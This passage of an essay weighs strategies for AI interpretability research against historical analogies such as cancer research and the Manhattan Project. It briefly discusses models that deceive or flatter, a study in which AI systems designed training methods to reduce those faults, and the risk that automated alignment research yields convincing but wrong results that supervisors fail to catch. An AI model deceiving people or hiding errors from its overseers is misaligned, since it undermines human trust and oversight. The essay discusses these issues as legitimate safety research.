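
The military used the uranium bomb without a full test because physicists had good reason to believe it would work, but doctors had to give leukaemia drugs to children to find out whether the drugs worked. Trial and error is reasonable when people can learn from the errors. If one failure by a very capable AI could be irreversible, Ngo has a stronger case for advance knowledge of AI than Marston had for advance knowledge of cancer.

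Both sides have some historical support. Researchers pursuing their own questions discovered reverse transcriptase and learned to grow poliovirus in tissue culture. But Newton and Darwin are a selective sample, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing. Basic discoveries can also take decades to become useful, as the discovery of *RAS* mutations did. A similar delay would be far too long if dangerous AI arrives within five years.

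Another commenter warned that curiosity had helped create the risk, since it drove much of the early progress in AI. Ngo answered that the early researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aim aside when it turned to building larger networks and improving their scores. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) responded to the same post by comparing interpretability today to Venetian glassmaking during its transformation in the 17th century.

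In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that understanding will carry over to new kinds of AI better than techniques do. His argument does not depend on lucky discoveries. He compares much current safety work to changing the settings of broken software until it happens to run again.

The failure of the 1965 respiratory syncytial virus vaccine supports his view, because the vaccine used a method that had worked against polio. But knowledge of drug resistance was useful against both leukaemia and HIV, though the two diseases needed different drugs.

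Smith and colleagues reply that much existing interpretability research does not transfer well either, and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. Both sides could be right, since understanding may transfer better than technique but researchers may not have it in time. The engineers of the F-1 rocket engine could not wait for understanding and relied on testing.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks combining the two approaches could give the worst of both. Working with a model's activations takes extra effort, and researchers who do it must still beat simpler methods on a practical task. If only the task score counts, teams will drop work that teaches them something about the model but doesn't beat those methods.

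Smith and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from deceiving people, then try that change. This answers the objection as long as teams choose such tasks and give credit for them.

### Is the goal itself mistaken?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers should try to explain an AI model by starting from its neurons and circuits. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model takes up terabytes of storage, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An explanation that short has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

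Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could not have reflected much of what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

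The argument about compression is a strong objection to the goal of explaining a whole model in terms one person can grasp, but a weaker objection to explaining a single behaviour. A human cell is also a complex system, yet one fused gene was enough to explain chronic myeloid leukaemia. Few cancers have turned out to be so simple, though, so simple explanations may be rare for model behaviours too.

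Interpretability has also produced better results since Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised its record in May 2025. Anthropic's work on test awareness has been useful in practice, but it relied on steering, which is close to the approach they recommend. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, in which researchers read and alter patterns spread across many neurons. The recent successes therefore support their alternative but contradict their broader claim about interpretability as a whole.

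### The deadline and automated research

Cancer research continued after 1976 passed without a cure, but interpretability researchers face a deadline that depends on how fast other people develop more capable AI. Amodei, who helps set that pace as the head of a leading AI company, wrote in 2025 that the forces driving this progress are "too powerful to stop", but that people can choose the order in which they build things.

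The Manhattan Project is the nearest historical parallel, because its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Their fear justified the cost and the gambles, but the theory of fission made the goal achievable. Similarly, a close deadline is a good reason to use partial methods now, but it doesn't make a complete explanation easier. Dearnaley expects that alignment research will probably not finish in time at its present rate. He proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

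Automated research might also speed up the work, which none of the historical missions could count on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI systems to invent training methods and data that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods greatly reduced the faults. They also worked on a test that the AI systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

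Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not improve the results. The researchers had only one attempt, so comparing their methods with the best of the AI systems' methods favors the AI systems. The result is still impressive, but the study covers training, not interpretability, and it depends on public tests that already measure each fault.

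*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could happen without such tests. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard for people to check. AI systems could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors detect. Developers would then believe they had made a new model safe when they had not, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

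Automation will therefore probably help most with chosen problems, where researchers can already tell whether a method works. When the goal is to detect most problems, automation could produce false findings faster than people can check them, which would repeat the virus programme's 1971 trouble on a larger scale.
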